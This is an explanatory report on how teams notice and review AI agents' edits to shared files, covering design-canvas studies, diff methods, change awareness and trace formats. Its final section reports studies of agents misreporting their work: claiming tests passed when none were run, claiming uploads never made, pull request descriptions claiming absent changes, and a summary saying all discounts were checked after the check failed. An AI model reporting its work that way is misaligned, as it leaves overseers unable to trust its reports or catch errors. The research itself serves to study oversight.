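| Cleo had interpreted the task in an unintended way | 10.59% | Worked alongside Cleo, instructed it or stopped it |
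| The quality had dropped too low | 15.29% | Worked alongside Cleo, instructed it or stopped it |
| The designer thought of a new task for Cleo | 15.29% | Instructed Cleo or stopped it |

Only two of these triggers concern something going wrong. Son and colleagues conclude that better agents would reduce those interventions but not remove the other reasons for watching. Designers often discovered what they preferred only when they saw a half-finished version, and a display that hides the work until the end would remove that opportunity.

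The researchers combined the logs and interviews into a decision model, which starts with whether the designer knows what the agent can do with this kind of task. Designers who didn't know tended to watch, often to the end, and held back even when they saw a reason to step in, because they wanted to find out how well the agent would do. Designers who did know left the agent to work on its own if their own work was much more important than its task, and otherwise they watched.

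When one of the triggers occurred, designers' responses depended on how busy they were, whether showing or telling was easier, and what they expected the agent to understand. Designers who had nothing else to do and found it easier to show than to explain edited the canvas. Those with other work in progress were more likely to give a spoken instruction. Designers stopped the agent when they thought it couldn't do the task or weren't sure how to intervene. Four sometimes left a problem uncorrected because they had their own work to do and correcting the agent was a burden.

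While the agent was running, designers kept reassessing which task mattered more. Those who had nearly finished their own work would start watching the agent again. Two designers timed their work to finish when the agent did, so that they could combine the results. Designers therefore often left the agent alone only temporarily, so a display has to make sense to someone who looks back at it halfway through a run.

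In 76 of the 255 turns, the designer never watched the agent's character move around the canvas, even though they had asked for the work and were using the same file.

The decision model describes how these 12 people behaved reasonably well, but the researchers built and adjusted it on the same 255 turns it describes and haven't tested it on anyone else. They also didn't vary the agent's speed, which probably has a large effect on how often people can join in. Each designer worked alone with the agent, so the studies don't cover a teammate who comes across an agent someone else started.

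Four participants wanted to control the agent by moving its character, either dragging it away from their area to make it work elsewhere or placing it beside an element that needed attention. Son and colleagues propose building this, along with an agent that pauses between operations when the designer's pointer approaches something it is working on. Either feature could reduce collisions. But someone watching closely isn't always about to intervene, so an agent that paused too readily would be annoying.

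### Agents that may only comment

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) describes a shared text editor that avoids collisions in another way, by not letting agents edit the text. A writer selects a passage, opens a comment and types an agent's name and a request. An indicator shows that the agent is "typing", and then its reply appears in the comment thread, where the whole team can read it. Anyone on the team can add the suggested text to the passage or replace the passage with it. The new text stays coloured until someone approves it.

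They chose this design partly because earlier research had found that edits carry social meaning among co-writers, who may take a change to their text as criticism. The design also helps with awareness, because an agent's words enter the document only when a person puts them there. Colleagues can follow the change much as they would any other edit, and they can ask that person about it.

Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor for a week, on their own writing projects or on an essay. Most were university staff or students. They could give each agent a profile describing its role and skills, and set up tasks for agents to run across the whole document. Everyone on a team could see, use and edit everything.

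In practice, the teams treated an agent's profile as the property of whoever had written it. They created 39 agents, and the logs contain 11 later changes to agents, ten of them made by the agent's creator. People worried that a colleague's change would alter their agent's behavior without their knowing. One participant saw his partner's agents as, in a way, the partner himself. Members of nearly all the teams were still happy to use each other's agents. One participant said, "I did feel comfortable using all people's agents", but did not want to update them.

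The teams also treated the agents' output as shared, and any member could accept or reject a suggestion that an agent made in a comment. Writers accepted 88 suggestions that answered their own comments, after about two minutes on average, and 48 that answered a colleague's comment, after about an hour on average. A few very long waits, including one of nearly 23 hours, raised the second average. So a comment, unlike a moving cursor, could reach colleagues who were away when the agent wrote it.

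The main complaint was that there was too much to read. Agents added 376 of the 468 comments while running tasks across documents. Lehmann and colleagues logged only 16 times that someone accepted a suggestion from these comments. However, acceptances from one team are missing, and a comment can be useful even if nobody inserts its text. Some participants felt overwhelmed and ignored many of the comments.

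Automatic tasks were unpopular for other reasons. One participant thought an automatic task had produced nothing and discovered the output only later. Teams could also have a task run when everyone had gone offline, for example. A second participant disliked the idea of an agent working while nobody was there, but a third liked returning to a summary of what had happened. Of the 67 tasks teams created, just seven had automatic triggers.

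Almost a quarter of participants did not feel in control of the text, even though no agent could edit it. One participant, who was on a video call with a writing partner, felt that the two of them were interacting more with the agents than with each other. Agents that can't edit the text can still take up attention that people would otherwise give to their colleagues.

The study had no version in which agents edited the text directly, so it can't show that comments work better than direct edits. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so some complaints about long-winded replies may not apply to newer models, though a better model could still leave comments all over a document.

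### When a whole page changes at once

An agent that edits directly can change a document without producing any of the cues that a telepointer or radar view depends on. For example, an agent might rewrite Carla's summary page in a single operation while she has it open.

1. The model composes the new version away from the page, and nothing changes on Carla's screen, however long this takes.
2. The software replaces the old page with the new one. A person would have placed a cursor in a sentence, deleted a few words and typed others, and Carla could have seen each action.
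3. Her screen updates once. If she is looking at her email, she misses the only visible event.
4. If she does see the update, it seems to affect the whole page. The agent may have copied most sentences across unchanged, but she has to rely on her memory of the old page to tell which ones.
5. She can't see the order of the changes either, so nothing suggests that the agent altered the price first and then removed the sentence that no longer agreed with it.
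6. She gets no chance to object. By the time she has found the missing sentence, the agent may be working on another file.

Feedthrough has failed here because Carla sees the result but not the actions that would have explained it. The pairs who used the plain overview had a milder version of this problem when pipes jumped to new positions, but they could at least ask their partners.

One remedy is for the agent to really work in small steps, as Cleo does. Carla can then follow it and intervene, but the job takes longer. Son and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail, with single operations for work that needs close oversight and larger milestones when speed matters more.

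Applying the whole rewrite first and then animating it slowly is riskier, because Carla might start correcting a sentence that the agent has already deleted. The dropped pieces of pipe caused the same kind of confusion, because they showed where the partner had been a moment earlier. If an editor animates finished work, it should label the animation as a replay.

The software can keep changed regions highlighted until Carla looks, so she doesn't have to be watching when the agent edits them. The highlights show her where the agent made changes, but not in what order or why. A deleted sentence needs a separate mark, and if the software treats the whole page as new, it will highlight all of it.

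Suggested edits leave the old text in place until someone decides on them, so Carla has a say before it changes. Reading them takes time, and the teams with hundreds of comments show how quickly people can stop doing it. Replay shows people what happened while they were away, and in what order, but it also takes time to watch. Son and colleagues mention Sidekick, a system that combines replay with summaries and unobtrusive cues for people whose agents work in the background.

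Neither research team tested these remedies against each other. Suggested edits look like the safest default for changes to a colleague's text. For a shared layout, small visible steps are probably better, since designers in the Figma studies learned so much from watching the work take shape.

Commercial products differ in how much joint work they allow. According to Son and colleagues, the design agents Figma Make and Lovable block people from intervening during a run, while the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor don't take people's direct edits into account as they work. Figma has since put an agent on its ordinary design canvas. Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 May 2026 and quotes Figma describing a way for people and agents to work together "on a multiplayer canvas". The agent was in open beta by late June, according to Design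 Compass' *Figma Design Agent Upgrade* (2026). heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent* reports that Figma didn't intend the agent to run in a separate chat window.

Putting an agent on Figma's shared canvas affects many people, since more than 690,000 paying teams use Figma, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. The agent changes what everyone with the file open is looking at, whether or not they asked for it. But teammates may not be able to see where it is working, and it may not recognise their edits. A team can check both in a few minutes with any shared editor. One person starts the agent, and a colleague with the same page open tries to say what it is doing. The colleague then moves something the agent has just made and waits to see whether the agent moves it back.

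## How can a team see what changed while nobody was watching?

A moving cursor helps only people who are watching it at the time. Suppose Ana asks the agent to update every document in the client's project folder to match the new price, then leaves for the evening. By morning it has edited 14 files. Ana, Ben and Carla now need change awareness, and they have to get most of it from the files themselves.

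People missed changes like these long before agents existed. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) describes a case from the Canadian town of Canmore, where developers and the town's administrative office passed the plan for a housing subdivision back and forth. In one version the developers added a gate across the main entrance road. Key staff missed it because it was a small mark in a complicated drawing with many other changes, and the office approved the plan. Nobody there realised until the gate had been built. The developers said they had told a member of staff.

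### Six questions, asked in three ways

The original workspace awareness framework had only a short list of questions about the past. Tam and Greenberg extended it for people who have been away for hours, days or weeks. These people first want to know whether anything has changed, and finding out should take almost no effort. In TeamWave, a program in which groups shared virtual rooms, users had to log in and look around each room to check for changes. They didn't visit often enough, missed changes when they did, and became reluctant to leave anything urgent there.

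Someone who knows that something has changed can then ask where, who, what, how, when and why. Each question can be about one object, one person or the whole workspace. Here is the framework applied to the agent's night of work.

| Question | About one object: Ben's spreadsheet | About one worker: the agent | About the whole folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Is the price table where I left it? | Which files did it open, and which did it edit? | Which parts of the folder changed? |
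| Who | Who has changed or read this sheet? | Who else edited the same files? | Who was in the folder overnight? |
| What | Which cells are different? | What did it do? | Which files are new, changed or gone? |
| How | How did the old figure become the new one? | How did it go about the job? | How does the folder differ from last night's? |
| When | Did the price change before or after my import? | In what order did it work? | When did most of the changes happen? |
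| Why | Why this figure? | Why did it go beyond the proposal? | Why are there two new subfolders? |

Ben looks after one file, so he needs that file's history, including edits by anyone other than the agent. Ana is responsible for the agent, which edited 14 files, and only a view organised by worker shows all those edits together. If the agent used her account, that view will mix its edits with her own. Carla is about to send the directors a complete set of documents, so she needs to see changes across the whole folder, because a file she has never opened may now contradict her page.

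"How" can refer to the steps or only to the result. In Tam and Greenberg's examples, a newspaper editor wants the finished article without the rough drafts, while a graphic artist may want to see how a colleague produced an effect. Ana probably wants only the result for most files, and the steps for any file that looks wrong. Tam and Greenberg expected that authors would have to explain most of the "why" themselves, because software couldn't work it out. An agent can now attach a reason to every edit, though that reason may not be the real cause.

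The framework is a checklist, and Tam and Greenberg did not test whether people miss fewer changes when software follows it. They applied it to PastDraw, their own unfinished drawing program, and found that the program mostly showed what had happened to individual objects. Its replay also included every edit, however trivial, and didn't show who had made it. File comparison tools also focus on individual items, usually showing one file at a time.

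### How a line diff works

The standard way to compare two versions of a text file goes back to the program diff, which Hunt and McIlroy (1976) described in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*. Diff looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of lines that appear in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It treats those lines as unchanged, any other line in the old version as deleted, and any other line in the new version as added.

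Here is a five-line page before and after the agent edits it.

| Line | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal summary | Proposal summary |
| 2 | Annual price: $48,000 | Annual price: $52,000 |
| 3 | Same price as last year | Support on weekdays |
| 4 | Support on weekdays | Delivery in 30 days |
| 5 | Delivery in 30 days | |

The simplest method fills in a grid with a row for each old line and a column for each new one. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the old lines down to that row and the new lines up to that column. If the cell's two lines are identical, its number is one more than the number diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the numbers directly above and to the left. Cells outside the grid count as zero.

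| | Summary | $52,000 | Support | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **$48,000** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Same price** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Support** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Delivery** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 3 in the bottom right corner means that the program can keep three lines. It works back from that corner through the matches to find them: "Delivery", "Support" and "Summary". The old price and the sentence about last year appear only in the old version, and the new price appears only in the new one, so the diff shows two deleted lines and one added line. Hunt and McIlroy's program gets the same result without filling in the whole grid, which would be slow for long files.

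The result is a shortest set of line changes that turns one version into the other, not a record of what the agent did. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, doesn't keep such a record either. Glodny (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge*, explains that each *commit*, or saved version, is a snapshot of the whole project, and Git works out the differences when someone asks for them. Git offers several methods for this, and they can produce different diffs from the same two files. Glodny constructed files for which one method marks everything after a one-line change as changed, although on real commits that method's diffs were on average only slightly longer than necessary.

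### What line diffs handle badly

Suppose the agent also moves the delivery line to the top of the page. The longest common subsequence is now "Summary" and "Support", because keeping "Delivery" would mean giving up both. The diff shows the delivery line deleted at the bottom and added at the top. If the agent had changed 30 days to 60 while moving the line, the diff would still show one deletion and one addition, and Carla would have to compare the two lines to notice the change. This comparison is harder in code. Brito and Valente (2021) point out in *RAID* that a moved function can appear as deleted lines in one file and added lines in another, far apart in the diff.

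Renaming causes similar trouble. Git doesn't record renames but infers them from how similar the files' contents are, so it can fail to link a new file to the old one when an agent moves only part of a large file. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, found that this kind of move was the most common reorganisation in a 21,000-line program written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models. Leith's tracing tool could not find the origin of 11.4 per cent of the code blocks until it also searched by function name. If an agent replaces "client" with "customer" throughout a contract, the diff marks every line that contains the word, so a more important edit on one of those lines is easy to miss.

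Reformatting can hide a serious error in plain sight. Here the agent has changed how a price list writes its amounts.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Basic: $12,000 | Basic: USD 12,000.00 |
| Standard: $31,500 | Standard: USD 31,500.00 |
| Premium: $52,000 | Premium: USD 25,000.00 |

A line diff correctly marks all three lines. Git can also compare words instead of lines, but that still marks all three amounts. Ben would probably spot the swapped digits in a list of three, but might not in a list of 200.

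The opposite problem is a tiny edit that changes the meaning. Adding "not" to "the client may cancel" takes up less of a diff than rewording a paragraph without altering its sense. *Atomizer* (2026) describes a commit in a real software project that replaced a call to the function getspnam, which looks up password records, with one to getpwnam, which looks up user accounts. The names look almost the same, and the commit also contained an unrelated correction, so a reader could easily have taken the two changes for a single fix.

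### Other ways to show a change

Several other methods make up for some of these weaknesses.

| Method | What it adds to a line diff | What a reader can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | Marks each edit as the author makes it | Edits made outside the editor or already accepted |
| Version history | Lets the reader choose which versions to compare | Steps between saved versions |
| Line attribution | Names whoever last changed each line | Deleted lines and earlier contributors |
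| Structure-aware diff | Can show a move as a move | What the author was trying to do |
| Splitting and reordering | Puts related edits together | Edits placed in the wrong group |

*Tracked changes* in a word processor suit a document that one person will approve. The marks disappear once somebody accepts or rejects them, so if Ana accepts everything at eight o'clock, Carla sees no marks at nine. An agent that replaces the file from outside the word processor may leave no marks at all. *Version history* is better for Carla because she can compare this morning's page with the one she last read, even if Ana has accepted the changes. But if the agent saved all its work as one version, the history won't show the price update separately from the agent's other changes.

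*Line attribution* shows who last changed each line, and when. Programmers get it from Git's blame command. If an agent's commit only reformatted a file, blame would name the agent beside every line it touched, including prices that Ben typed. Newer tools also link lines to the conversation behind them. *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these tools. Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line to a whole session with an agent, which may cover many unrelated tasks. PromptTrace links it to a single prompt, which may be only "go ahead".

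Their own tool, Tracybot, links the line to the request that changed the code, the planning messages that led up to it, and the agent's replies. It keeps earlier conversations about a line after later edits and lists conversations whose lines no longer exist. A similar tool could help Carla with her deleted sentence, but Tracybot works only with code.

When someone edits a block that the agent wrote, Tracybot compares the old and new versions and still credits the agent if they are similar enough, so a person who only tidies the spacing doesn't become the author. But if Ben corrected one digit in a long block, the tool could still attribute the corrected figure to the agent. In a survey, 24 people judged screenshots of five cases, and in four of the cases more than 83 per cent agreed with the attribution. They also found a choice between "human" and "agent" too simple for code that both had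 worked on. None of them had used the tool, so the survey shows that the labels seem reasonable but doesn't show whether they help anyone understand a change.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single label on a whole set of changes hides which parts the agent wrote, while labels on every line clutter the page. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether they wanted to see an agent's history during review. One thought it would show which sections needed a closer look, and another didn't care where code came from if it worked and looked good.

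*Structure-aware diffs* compare the parts of a program instead of its lines. The software turns each version into a syntax tree, a map of how its functions, statements and values fit together. It can then report that a part has moved or a value has changed, and ignore a new line break. According to *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (2024), such diffs have helped professional developers understand complex changes, but they sometimes match the wrong parts and describe a change the author didn't intend. Brito and Valente's tool, RAID, adds information about moved and reorganised code to an ordinary diff. After eight professional developers used it for three months, they concluded that it could reduce the effort of reviewing such changes.

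In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved further from the text with a tool that maps the whole program after each agent edit. Colours show which components and connections the agent added, modified or removed, and the developer can zoom in for detail. Twelve developers, eight of them doctoral students, used it for a week on their own projects.

One participant had asked an agent to make an accessibility app "more robust". The legend on Rasoi's map showed one removal, which turned out to be a sound that warned users. Another participant had asked for a program to be split into modules but saw no new modules on the map. The code was broken when they ran it. Ten of the twelve participants said Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, but only two said it made them trust the agent more.

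Changes like these are easy to overlook in a long diff. The study didn't compare the map with an ordinary diff, though, so the developers might have found the same problems without the map. The map also leaves out most details to stay readable, so it would be a poor way to find a wrong price. One participant who worked on physics simulations found it too broad for some questions.

*Splitting* a large change means dividing it into groups of edits that each serve one purpose. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately after it was split into related groups. But some edits have to stay together. For example, if one edit removes "local" from a program's list of storage options and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite", applying either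 alone stops the program from loading.

Jiang and colleagues had an agent propose an ordered series of commits for each agent-written change, then checked that the code could still load its tests after each commit. If it couldn't, they had the agent revise the series, and merged commits as a last resort. This left no broken versions in the series for any of the 131 changes they tried, whereas 20.6 to 37.4 per cent of the series from four other methods contained at least one.

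They then gave the split histories to other coding agents that were repairing bugs. The success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 per cent with one model and from 30.8 to 36.0 per cent with another. The repair agents also received a pointer to the commit that had probably caused the bug, which may account for much of the gain. In one case, an agent kept doubting a correct repair because a commit message was misleading. The experiment had no human readers, but such a message could mislead a person too.

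Teams can also change the order in which people read the files. Review tools usually list them alphabetically. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers in which only 10.2 per cent considered this the best order and almost 64 per cent worried that it might make them miss bugs. The survey recorded opinions, but the paper also describes an experiment in which 106 developers were 64 per cent less likely to find a defect in the last file than in the first. For the agent's 14 files, listing Ben's spreadsheet first would be an easy improvement, since the other documents take their prices from it.

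### Does a large change mean the agent did too much?

A long diff can look like evidence that the agent made changes nobody needed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested this in a November 2026 study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They analysed 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. Most of the runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects for which the developers' own solutions are available. For each run, the researchers did the following:

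1. They replayed the agent's recorded edits and noted which step had written each line.
2. They divided the final change into units, each a continuous block of changed lines. A new file counted as one unit.
3. They restored one unit to its original state and left everything else in place.
4. They reran the task's tests. If a test now failed, the unit was needed. If they all still passed, it was unneeded.

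In their example, a function that reads dates crashes when given empty text. The agent's change has four units: the fix, a check on the type of input, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Of the four, only the fix is needed, because removing any of the others doesn't make a test fail.

The agents' changes were much larger than the developers', but the difference depended on which lines the researchers counted.

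| Lines counted on SWE-bench Verified | Median model's total, relative to the developers' |
|---|---|
| All changed lines | 2.33 times |
| Lines outside test files | 1.09 times |
| Lines in code units only | 0.86 times |

The agents' extra edits consisted of test edits and unneeded units. Tests made up 61 per cent of them and documentation another 13 per cent. The benchmark stores the developers' tests separately, so the figure of 2.33 counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. The figure is a fair measure of how much more a reader receives, but it doesn't measure waste well.

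On average, about 11 per cent of the code units in an agent's change weren't needed to pass the tests, compared with about 14 per cent for developers. This doesn't clearly show that agents add less unneeded code, because the tests don't cover everything a program should do. When Goel and colleagues also counted a unit as needed if it made the program behave like the developer's version, the unneeded share fell to about 7.5 per cent for agents and 3 per cent for developers. That standard favours the developers, since their own solution defines it. Goel and colleagues didn't ask human reviewers which units they would have removed.

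The results differed on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features. 58 per cent of the extra edits were code, and about 20 per cent of the agents' code units were unneeded, roughly the same share as for developers. An overnight job is probably more like these tasks than like a single bug fix.

A large change takes time to read even when little of it is waste. Extra tests can be valuable: the agents' tests caught 68.1 per cent of the bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 45.6 per cent for the existing tests in the same files. But someone has to check that they test the right thing. Unneeded code, which a diff shows in the same way as the fix, also has to be read, because 89 per cent of the unneeded units that the researchers could check altered the program's behaviour.

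Automatic pruning removes only part of this burden. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their own changes and drop any they couldn't justify. The models removed about a third of the unneeded units, but about a third of what they removed was needed. Removing whatever the agent's and the project's existing tests didn't require cut two thirds of the unneeded units, but more than half of the units it removed were needed, and about 11 per cent of the changes no longer solved the task.

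### What a perfect diff leaves out

Even a diff that recognises every move and rename, ignores formatting and highlights the one wrong number compares only two states of the files. Much of what the agent did overnight doesn't appear in either state.

Version history doesn't show mistakes that an agent fixed before committing, but session transcripts can. Leith searched Claude's transcripts for tests that failed and later passed after an edit. In 15 of 105 instances of writing code, Claude had made an error and fixed it before committing. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and three came from tests that Claude had failed to update after a correct change.

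The diff also leaves out most of the agent's experiments. Goel and colleagues found that only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code units came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing a bug or trying out an idea. Agents nearly always delete their temporary scripts and debugging messages, which makes the diff easier to read but hides signs that the job was difficult. If the agent spent an hour trying to link the proposals directly to Ben's spreadsheet and gave up because the links kept breaking, the next person to have that idea won't learn from the diff that it was tried.

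Reading a file leaves no mark on it. Tam and Greenberg wanted software to show which parts of a workspace people had looked at, partly because a colleague who reads a change and doesn't object may have accepted it. PastDraw couldn't show this for people who looked without editing. Coding agents usually list their searches and the files they read in a separate trace. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) describes developers following that trace live but rarely going back to it.

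A diff also doesn't show checks that find nothing wrong. The project folder contains a sheet of customer discounts, which the new price may have made out of date. In the morning the sheet is as Ben left it, so its diff is empty. The diff would be empty whether the agent had checked every discount against the new price or had never opened the file.

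## How much detail should a report of agent work contain?

Ana could check an action log to see whether the agent opened the sheet of customer discounts, but a night's work can produce hundreds of entries, and she would have to find the right one. The agent's closing message takes her a minute to read but may not mention the discounts. A report should fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how much people can read and how badly missing something would affect them.

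### Agents write faster than people read

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that put agents' output at 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second and average adult reading speed at about 5.3. On those figures, agents write six to nine times as fast as people read, though both numbers need some qualification.

The output rates come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. Some of that output, including 41 per cent of Codex's, is reasoning that nobody can read in the logs because both products encrypt it there. The rates also leave out the time agents spend waiting for tools. Over a whole request, which took 4.3 minutes on average, the study's totals work out at roughly 18 tokens per second,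 a little over three times reading speed.

The reading speed comes from a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert, who estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. A token is about three quarters of an English word, which gives 5.3 tokens per second. People probably read code and command output more slowly, though they also skim.

Some of the other comparisons in *ParallelPilot* are weaker. An estimate that agents write five to seven times faster than people can read comes from a personal blog, as does a comparison in lines of code. Long and colleagues also say that a single user task produces 12 actions and 3,200 words. Those figures come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), where they describe only sessions in which a model rated the user as an expert. Across about 400,000 sessions, prompts produced an average of about 10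 actions and 2,400 words, and novices' prompts typically produced five actions and 600 words.

Even the average is a lot to read. At Brysbaert's speed, 2,400 words take ten minutes, and a typical session has about four prompts.

### Do longer traces help people check?

More detail is useful only if people can find the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. The agent's trace lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots.

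One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, but the basket held two. Participants also found the trace repetitive and hard to pick up again after looking away.

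The researchers then tried three shorter displays with 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative than these percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake, because a sensible series of steps can still include a wrong price.

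People are also poor judges of which format helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed short reasoning traces in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. Some of the traces had one planted error.

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
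| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| One of several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The favourite format, a plan followed by its steps, was one of the worst for locating errors. But the traces averaged fewer than four steps, so the experiment can't show how people cope with traces of 400 steps. The comparison is also uneven, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual questions for only two of the formats.

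Research on longer traces relies more on what people say about them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries of it. The summaries are not necessarily more accurate, since leaving out awkward details can make a text easier to read.

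In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Some found the agents' traces too dense to follow, and one often missed the end of a run while watching for it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that long reasoning traces can make people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly.

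Pu and colleagues built a panel, Sidecar, that picks out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a trial with 16 people, it helped them notice things they had forgotten to specify, and they spent 13 per cent of their waiting time away from the task, down from 35 per cent. But participants reported more mental effort with the panel, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the run, which takes effort even when the list is short.

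### Omissions, false claims and misleading emphasis

People who can't use the full trace fall back on a summary, usually one that the agent wrote about its own work. It may have any of these faults:

- **Omission.** The summary leaves out something the reader needed, such as the fact that the agent replaced a formula in Ben's spreadsheet with a typed number.
- **False claim.** According to the summary, the agent checked every discount, but in fact the check stopped early with an error.
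- **Misleading emphasis.** The summary includes the line "Simplified the terms from nine clauses to eight". This is true, but few readers would guess that the missing clause gave the client the right to cancel.

These faults need different remedies. Ana can check a false claim against the log, but when the report omits something, she has no claim to check. Even if she confirms that the terms now have eight clauses, she may still not know what the client lost.

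Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much coding agents leave out of their reports by comparing their final messages with the logs of their tool calls in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the session's actions.

The omission rate sounds worse than it is. The study's method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims can cover at most four actions, even if one of the claims is "updated all 14 files". Many of the logged actions are also searches and file reads that nobody needs to hear about. The study didn't separate these from actions with consequences, so it can't show how often agents leave out something important. It does show that a sparse report is a weak warning sign, because reports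 on code that developers later changed or removed omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports on code they left alone.

In the same study, one agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no command that would have done so.

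Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are. A language model judged 35.3 per cent of claims to be unsupported, but it agreed with human coding on only 56 per cent of a sample of 99, and its errors mostly favoured the agent. They also didn't compare the 15 model versions in their data, so the study can't show whether newer models report their work more accurately.

A study of pull requests gives a firmer, though narrower, count. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored how well each description fitted the code changes:

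- 40 per cent of the score depended on whether the agent had changed the kinds of file that the description mentioned.
- 30 per cent depended on whether the description's length suited the size of the change.
- 30 per cent depended on whether its wording suited the type of task.

The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 per cent. The researchers then sorted 432 mismatches by hand, including partial ones. Of these mismatches, the most common type, at 45.4 per cent, was a description that claimed work not in the diff. Another 22.0 per cent understated the scope of the change, and 18.8 per cent contained placeholder or generic text.

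The true rate of mismatches is probably higher than 1.7 per cent. In a test on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score detected only about 55 per cent of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The score also can't show whether an agent that edited the right file fixed the bug it described.

Project maintainers accepted 28.3 per cent of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0 per cent of the rest, and the flagged ones they accepted took 55.8 hours to merge instead of 16.0. The association remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Some of the flagged pull requests may have been unfinished, with descriptions of work the agent never did, so maintainers didn't necessarily notice that the descriptions were inaccurate. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and Gong and colleagues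 advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

A diff exposes an agent's false claim to have made a change, because the change isn't there, but it doesn't expose a false claim about a test or a check.

Misleading emphasis is the hardest fault to measure. The nearest attempt is a score that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use to find out whether a report resembles the agent's original plan more than its actual work. They reduce all three to sequences of broad action types, then use the longest common subsequence, the same idea that underlies a line diff:

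score = (steps the report shares with the plan − steps it shares with the log) ÷ steps in the report

Suppose an agent plans to read the files, edit them and run the tests, but it runs the tests first, then reads and edits the files. Its report lists reading, editing and testing, in that order. All three steps match the plan in order, but only reading and editing match the log in order, so the score is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or one third. Every item in the report is true, but a reader would assume that the edited version had passed the tests.

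Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and those are the sessions where readers most need to hear about a departure. The measure is coarse, because it uses only six types of action and most reports make few claims. It also doesn't show that anything in a report is false.

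### A worked example

Suppose Ana's agent performed 400 actions overnight, six of which have consequences she should know about. That run is long but not extraordinary. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session had 25 tool calls, 10% of sessions had at least 176, and 1% had at least 1,438.

The agent writes a ten-line summary. Five lines accurately describe routine edits. The other five cover some of the consequential actions, with varying success.

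| What the agent did | How it appears in the summary |
|---|---|
| Changed the price in Ben's spreadsheet | Accurately |
| Deleted a sentence from Carla's page | Accurately |
| Changed a contract that the client had already signed | Accurately |
| Started checking 40 discounts, but the check failed after three | "Checked all discounts" |
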